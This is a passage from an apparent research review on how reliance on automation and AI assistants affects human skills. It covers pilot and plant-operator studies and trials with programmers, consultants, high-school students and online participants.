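The speed of forgetting affects how quickly a temporary advantage of AI can lead to lasting reliance on it. In one set of simulations, which also included some random switching, Lambiotte temporarily raised $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When the higher value lasted 15 time units, all populations later went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is four months. With faster forgetting, a shorter period was enough.

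People can more easily return to working without AI if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that a population can get stuck relying on AI only if the effect of skill loss is stronger than the effect of this crowding. It also finds that people who keep working alone stay more skilled than AI users, which partly protects independent work when average skill falls. In Lambiotte's simulations, a population can get stuck under a narrower range of conditions when AI works better for skilled users.

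The people in these simulations copy others and don't plan ahead. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a worker who does plan should do. A low-skilled worker earns 15 by giving a training task to AI and 10 by doing it herself, but doing it herself gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. She should do the training task and leave routine tasks to AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a highly skilled worker earns 100 on a novel task, compared with 1 for the AI. If AI could do novel tasks too, she would have much less reason to practise.

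Lambiotte's threshold also depends on how fast people relearn compared with how often they reconsider using AI. In the weekly illustration, skills adapt over about five weeks, whereas at Caosun and Aral's rate they take years. If people reconsider every week but relearn at that slower rate, Lambiotte's approximate formula puts the threshold at about 0.01, so they would stop using AI only if it became almost worthless. If they reconsider once a year, the threshold is about 0.38. Both learning rates are illustrative, so the models can show how a population might get stuck using AI but not how likely that is.

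## What automation did to pilots and plant operators

Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people keep and lose skills in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where machines took over routine work long before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, where operators keep a continuous industrial process at its target values. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

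Taking manual control of a plant requires practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may control the plant like a beginner. When the output swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her last correction was too large. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over only when something is abnormal.

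To find a fault, an operator must know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, so they risked deskilling, or losing skills they already had. Their successors had no such experience and risked never-skilling, or never developing those skills.

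Even a fully skilled operator is at a disadvantage if she has to take over suddenly. Operators who controlled the process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. The clinic programmer was at a similar disadvantage when she had to find a fault in code she had only skimmed.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies also often ask operators to check a computer's decisions, even though they installed the computer because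 it makes better decisions than the operators do.

One remedy is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Another is simulator training, which has to teach general strategies because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get on the job, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Singh and colleagues reached a similar result for more reliable AI.

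### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data of its own. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

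After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the changeable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This doesn't contradict the older experiments on attention, because sessions of half an hour are too short to test them. These people could do the monitoring, but they seem to have given it too little attention when they had other work. They were also unlikely to have lost any skill in two hours. They had the same problem as Ruth, the reviewer who approved code without looking.

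Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from relying too much on automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also showed automation bias and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. An employer who only tells reviewers to be careful will therefore probably not reduce the bias much.

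Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A company that plants errors in code reviews runs the same risk unless it tells reviewers afterwards which errors it planted.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 and had an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours. The plane's autopilot moves the controls, its flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make, and its flight management computer follows the route. The researchers switched off different systems in a simulator and graded the pilots as they flew.

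The pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 23% with only the flight director on, and 15% with both off. None of these differences was statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

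The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to find their way using radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training but none still practised.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
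| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Take the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others could mostly operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the lagging altimeter with the others, which were working, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said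 they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others.

An overseer must notice that something is odd and then work out what is wrong, and these pilots found the second step much harder.

About every two minutes, except during the failure tests, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time with the autopilot and flight director both off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they spend that time thinking about something else. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots and no random assignment, the correlation could also mean that less able navigators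 are more easily distracted.

The study has no record of how well these pilots had navigated years earlier, so it can't measure how much skill they lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure skill loss, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

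### Recent practice and total experience

Whether hand-flying skills appear intact also depends on how finely researchers measure them. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet. In the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson recorded small control movements and gave pilots a harder task. In a simulator, 66 Boeing 737 pilots flew an instrument approach through cloud and crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They then had to abandon the landing.

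Examiners rated handling as desirable for 78% of the pilots and tolerable for the other 22%. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15. All of the pilots had passed their licence check just before the experiment, so pilots can evidently pass it even if their manual flying is weak.

A pilot's total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but recent hand flying did. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach, with a correlation of about 0.44 after allowing for total hours. Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures and found a relationship in twelve, compared with about four expected by chance.

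In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. They grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, and found that the long-haul pilots were less precise. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily but also make only a few flights a month, so the result shows the effect of little practice, whether automation or infrequent flying caused it.

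Neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less. Ebbatson's pilots could often choose when to fly by hand, and those who were good at it may have chosen to do so more often. That explanation fits the long-haul result less well, since pilots don't choose the length of their route on each flight.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also reports that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. So control skills do decline, but the mistakes in navigation and diagnosis were more frequent and more serious. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found the same pattern outside aviation, with unused skills fading faster in mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones.

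### Advice, audits and minimum practice

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2013), that meant periods of low workload, including some cruise flight. The advice is cautious, but following it mostly exercises the control skills that last longest. It gives pilots little practice at working out where they are or which instrument is wrong.

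Practice on real flights also carries a risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was good. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer, ended up slightly too high, and switched off the flight director to continue on basic instruments. The pilot couldn't keep the approach stable, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators named his inadequate manual skill as a significant factor. Other pilots told Ebbatson they felt caught between losing their skills on autopilot and exceeding the airline's limits without it.

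In 2016, three years after the alert, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the FAA. Gan and Gan report that the audit found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learn to use and monitor automation also stay proficient at manual flight. The FAA also had no good way to find out how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting the extra practice it had asked for.

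Some US rules do set a minimum. Gan and Gan give two examples:

- An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, or do 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

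Three landings show that a pilot has landed recently, but they are little evidence that she can navigate without the computer. The reactor rules come closer to what an overseer needs because they include faults and a test. They still can't cover a fault nobody has thought of, and the pilots in Casner's study who had practised strange instrument readings were no better at handling them.

The measurement problem has continued since the audit. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the just over 20 airlines surveyed admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on passenger flights, and that pilots avoid it because they fear the flight data will show them straying outside the limits. One respondent said that less experienced pilots practise least. A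 separate analysis of one airline's flights found that 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot, though this didn't necessarily lead to bad landings.

The European aviation regulator EASA reissued its guidance, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and Halldale reports that they include assessing the risk before flying manually.

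### Flying became safer anyway

Airline flying became much safer during the decades when cockpit automation spread. In the same alert that warned about manual errors, the FAA credited automatic flight systems with improving safety, according to the aviation magazine Flying. A reader could reasonably ask why it matters if pilots are worse at using radio beacons.

In a hypothetical example, pilots have ten accidents in some number of flights before automation. Automation prevents eight of them, but the loss of manual skill causes one new one. Flying is now more than three times as safe, even though one of the three remaining accidents comes from lost skill. Automation can therefore weaken pilots' skills and still be well worth having. Giving it up to protect those skills would be a mistake, but so would treating the safety record as proof that they are intact. The record measures how well pilots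 and automation perform together, and engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

The case for automation would be weaker if it prevented fewer accidents or failed more often. Airlines also regularly test their pilots in simulators, a safeguard that most employers lack.

### From cockpits to AI assistants

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. They expect oversight to be harder than in older systems, partly because long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against, and partly because repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue. A pilot can compare several altimeters with an assigned altitude, while the clinic programmer can run tests but has no instrument that shows whether a booking system is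 right.

The pilots' loss of mental rather than physical skills is a bad sign for people who use AI assistants. Programmers hand over work that is almost entirely mental, such as keeping track of a system's state and working out why it goes wrong, and this work is closer to what pilots got worse at. But a study of Boeing 747 pilots can't show how fast programmers forget, and a programmer who reads and corrects AI code all day may get more practice at diagnosis than a pilot on a long flight.

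The programmer also usually has more time. She could spend all night on the double booking, search for similar bugs and ask a colleague, whereas a pilot near a stall has seconds. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. So slow relearning on the job is a workable fallback in much office work, though not in a cockpit, provided someone notices the fault.

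Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. That condition is harder to meet with AI, because a language model's wrong answer can look as polished as a right one.

The most important difference may be that Casner's pilots learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation, whereas many people now start using an AI assistant while they are still learning the job. The lasting skills of veteran pilots are therefore weak evidence of what those beginners will be able to do. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on early training in flying by hand.

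## Trials with programmers

The trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is about never-skilling, because it tested what happens when people have an AI assistant from their first hour with something new.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week and had tried AI assistants, but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library, a collection of ready-made code, for running several tasks at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run. Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, calls the participants "mostly junior", although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

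Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 of them to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. Everyone got written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, had access to the programmer's code and could produce a complete, correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts, and nobody could use AI for it.

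The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one trial in 100 (p = 0.01).

Anthropic describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) repeats the figure as a "17% reduction". But the gap between 50% and 67% is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about 25% lower. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, so the exact size is uncertain by a point or two.)

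AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit also made the measured difference smaller, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished. The group without AI did better on the quiz even though some of its members had not completed the work it covered.

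In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster and the quiz gap was more than twice as large as in the main trial (d = 1.7). Many people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial. In two earlier pilots, about 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Trials that don't check for this will tend to underestimate any effect of AI, because some people in the no-AI group will have used it.

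The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors helped people learn Trio. For example, Python prints a warning if a programmer sets up an operation but never waits for it to run, and to see why, she has to understand how Trio schedules tasks. Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI became better at debugging by fixing such errors themselves. That is plausible, but the trial didn't vary how many errors people met, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the comparison of question types.

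### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
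| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, the top three groups averaged about 69% and the bottom three about 33%. The top three did about as well as people without AI, but this doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that the trial randomised access to AI but let people choose how to use it. Someone who already understands how programs handle several tasks at once may need to ask only about concepts, while someone who is lost is more likely to paste in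 error messages.

Two quite different explanations fit the scores:

- The 12 high scorers would also have scored 69% without AI, and the 12 low scorers would have scored 65%. AI then cost the first group nothing and the second group 32 points.
- The high scorers would have scored 85% without AI, and the low scorers 49%. AI then cost everyone 16 points, however they used it.

Both interpretations fit the averages of 67% without AI and 51% with it. If the first is right, people should change how they use the assistant, but if the second is right, that may do little good. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or for finished code.

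People who were recorded typing out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. This is weak evidence that retyping, a popular remedy, doesn't teach much.

### A trial with a coding agent

The quiz came minutes after the task, so it measured what people picked up in one session. With more practice the AI users might have caught up, or the others might have forgotten what they had learned. The trial can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. Participants also earned a flat fee and didn't need Trio for their jobs, so they had less reason to study it than an employee who did.

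The assistant was also much weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, which edit files and run programs themselves. A more capable model would have made little difference on these two tasks, since GPT-4o could already solve them. But people using an agent would have had less to type, read and ask, so Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave each of 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half worked with an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. All the students then answered questions about their own code from memory and spent 20 minutes adding features with the limited chatbot.

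The agent users built better websites in less time but understood them less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With the agent, knowledge of web programming no longer predicted how good the first website was, though it still predicted how well users understood it. A teacher who graded only the websites would have had trouble telling novices from experts.

Part of that gap may reflect memory for details, since some questions asked which functions appeared in the code, and people remember what they have typed. Agent users also did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for. But they were not clearly worse at predicting how code changes would affect the website, which is arguably what they would most need to know to maintain it.

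Without the agent, its users still extended their websites slightly better than the chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users' better first websites, because among students whose first websites were equally good, the chatbot users did better. But that comparison is weaker than it looks, because a student who needed an agent to reach a given score was probably already a weaker programmer than one who reached it without that help.

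Agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, and those who accepted them automatically scored 62%. The groups had seven and six people, who chose how to review, so this comparison has the same flaw as the comparison of the six patterns. Even those who accepted changes file by file scored below the chatbot users' average.

### Consultants who did data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, studied people who mostly couldn't manage the work without AI, whereas those in the programmers' trial mostly could and learned something by doing it. In spring 2024 the researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) data-science problems outside their usual work, such as writing Python to clean and merge two datasets. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 was a useful guide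 but gave wrong answers if people just handed it the problem. They randomly assigned consultants to use either ChatGPT, with some training, or ordinary resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. The main analysis covers the 487 who completed both tasks.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. In coding, they scored 14 points below BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI, while the other consultants scored 63 points below. Both groups of consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT and did equally well.

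AI greatly increased consultants' success on the tasks they did with it but didn't change how well they performed without it. This is probably because the group working without AI hadn't learned much. None of its members solved the coding task completely, and according to BCG's *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* (2024), people who had done that task scored no better on a question about coding syntax than people who hadn't. AI can reduce learning only where people would have learned by working alone, so consultants who would have made no progress without it miss little learning by using it.

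A five-question test is also crude. Many consultants presumably already knew the answer to one question, the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. BCG also notes that nobody had told them there would be a test, so they had little reason to study as they worked.

### Can someone else maintain the code?

If the programmer at the clinic company doesn't understand her software, a colleague might be able to take over, depending on whether the AI wrote code that other people can work with.

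Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. First, some participants added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI finished about 31% faster. The researchers then randomly assigned each new participant one of these versions to extend without AI. The new participants took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI.

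This result is good news about the code, but it isn't evidence about the skill of the people who wrote it. It also depends on having a colleague who can still work without AI. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, so it covers code that people wrote with chat and autocomplete tools, in pieces small enough to read. The result may not hold for a system that agents have been extending for a year.

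### Twice the output at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

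By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. In their main estimate, He and colleagues compare each developer before and after taking up AI with coworkers in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The changes also became larger, which is evidence against the suspicion that people met the target by splitting their work into small pieces.

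The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a large increase in the total number of changes helped hold that share down, and the number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. Developers also reverse a change only if somebody notices the fault, so the double-booking bug could sit in the clinic software for months without adding to the count. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. They say they can't rule out harm to quality.

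Other studies of output have had conflicting results. He and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made people 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and one in which experienced open-source developers became 19% slower. Balepur and colleagues note that the researchers who found the slowdown have since acknowledged flaws such as selection bias. The age of the code may explain some of the difference. At the company, AI use raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant. He and colleagues also cite their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, which found that work sped up in the short term but code became more complex in the long term.

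None of these figures measures what the developers could do without AI. The company's records do show changes in code review, which gives developers practice in reading other people's code closely. The number of pull requests about tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

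Code review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People there typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes were probably AI-written too, since the analysis could only count AI use that left a trace.

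Developers' accounts of their own work are less one-sided. In a survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they also reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as much as before. If they are right, AI has changed how they debug without taking debugging away from them, but a survey can't show whether the new way maintains the skill.

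Competitive programming has better records because contests regularly rate each person. Fan cites a study by Yao (2026) in which relying on AI during practice predicted smaller skill gains among people who used AI as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement. As in the trial with Trio, though, people chose how to use AI.

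## Trials with students and other learners

In the trials that gave programmers a full assistant, the programmers chose whether to ask for explanations or finished code, so those trials can't show how much the choice mattered. In a trial in Turkey, researchers tested this more directly by deciding which kind of help each class would get.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. The trial covered about 15% of the term's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled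 a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had either a plain chatbot running on GPT-4 or a tutor version of it. The tutor's longer hidden instructions contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes drawn up by teachers, and an order never to give away the full solution.

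In one problem, students must find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to $2x - 3y + 5 = 0$. If a student asked for the answer, the plain chatbot would typically give it. The tutor would ask what she had tried, and if she didn't know where to start, it would ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The plain chatbot also had instructions to tutor her, but it had a further instruction to follow her instructions carefully.

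The estimates in a working paper on the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, imply these average scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor with hints | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the classes without AI, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores, though the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against treating these results from the tutor as evidence that it improved learning.

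Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor gave hints and had the right answers. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot, which used GPT-4, for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It may have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's wrong methods had misled students by comparing practice problems with their matching exam problems. If so, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The chatbot's errors of logic lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. (There was a weak sign that its arithmetic errors carried over.) Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as errors of logic did, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the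 arithmetic errors. Both results are consistent with students copying answers without working through them.

The chat logs are consistent with this. Students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer. Those with the tutor sent more messages, and over the sessions they increasingly tried the problems themselves and asked for help when stuck. Today's models would solve nearly all of these problems, so students would rarely copy a wrong answer but would have even more reason to copy.

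The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. AI also narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but not on the exam.

The evidence comes from one subject at one school when chatbots were new, and students took the exams minutes after practising. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions. A better tutor might have raised exam scores.

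### When the help disappears without warning

The Turkish students knew they would have to take an exam alone. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026, Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 adults and took the AI away without warning.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 problems with fractions. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, the AI group solved 57% and the people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

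The researchers' exclusions may have inflated that gap. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. So the group without AI probably lost most of its weakest members, while the AI group kept nearly all of its own. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, the full AI group would have averaged about 55% and the full group without AI about 54%.

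The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. Exclusions were then about equal, at 12% and 13%. The researchers also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the change of screen was distracting. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a much smaller difference than in the first experiment but still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

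A third experiment used pairs of short texts with a multiple-choice question, like those in the American SAT exam. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. Among the 168 people analyzed, the AI group got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the others. The AI group skipped 8% of these questions or answered them too fast to have read the texts, compared with 1% for the others.

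The adults who used AI had missed practice, since the others had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions, but the AI group may also have stopped trying. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and skipped problems counted as wrong. Giving up explains only part of the gap, though, because in the second experiment the AI group solved only about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others.

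Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. Their experiments don't test this explanation or show whether the effect lasts as long as an hour.

They did ask people in the second experiment how they had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
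| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

All of the loss is among people who asked for answers, and the four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. Hints could still be harmful, though, if the people who asked for them were more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. That was presumably true of the 37 people who ignored the AI. They worked without AI, as the people with no access did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems.

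### Putting a price on help

Researchers can change how much people rely on AI by charging for it, without telling them how to use it. Wu and colleagues did this in their logic-puzzle experiment, where 124 people used five clues to put six objects in order and earned a point for each correct puzzle. During the middle 20 minutes, one group could pay 0.1 points per request to see where one object belonged, another group could pay 0.18 points, and a third group couldn't get help. The help was always correct.

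People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. The number of objects people correctly placed per minute, measured before and after the period with help, rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help.

This is the order one would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help, pass only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for people who had had expensive help. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

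Once the analysis allowed for initial ability, the share of time people spent reasoning before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests didn't. An extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. People chose when to ask, so this could again reflect differences between them. But it suggests that someone who thinks first and then asks several times may lose less than someone who asks once, straight away.

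### Tutors that raised scores

In the experiments with fractions, texts and puzzles, people without AI worked alone on tasks they could already partly do. AI has produced better results when it was used to teach.

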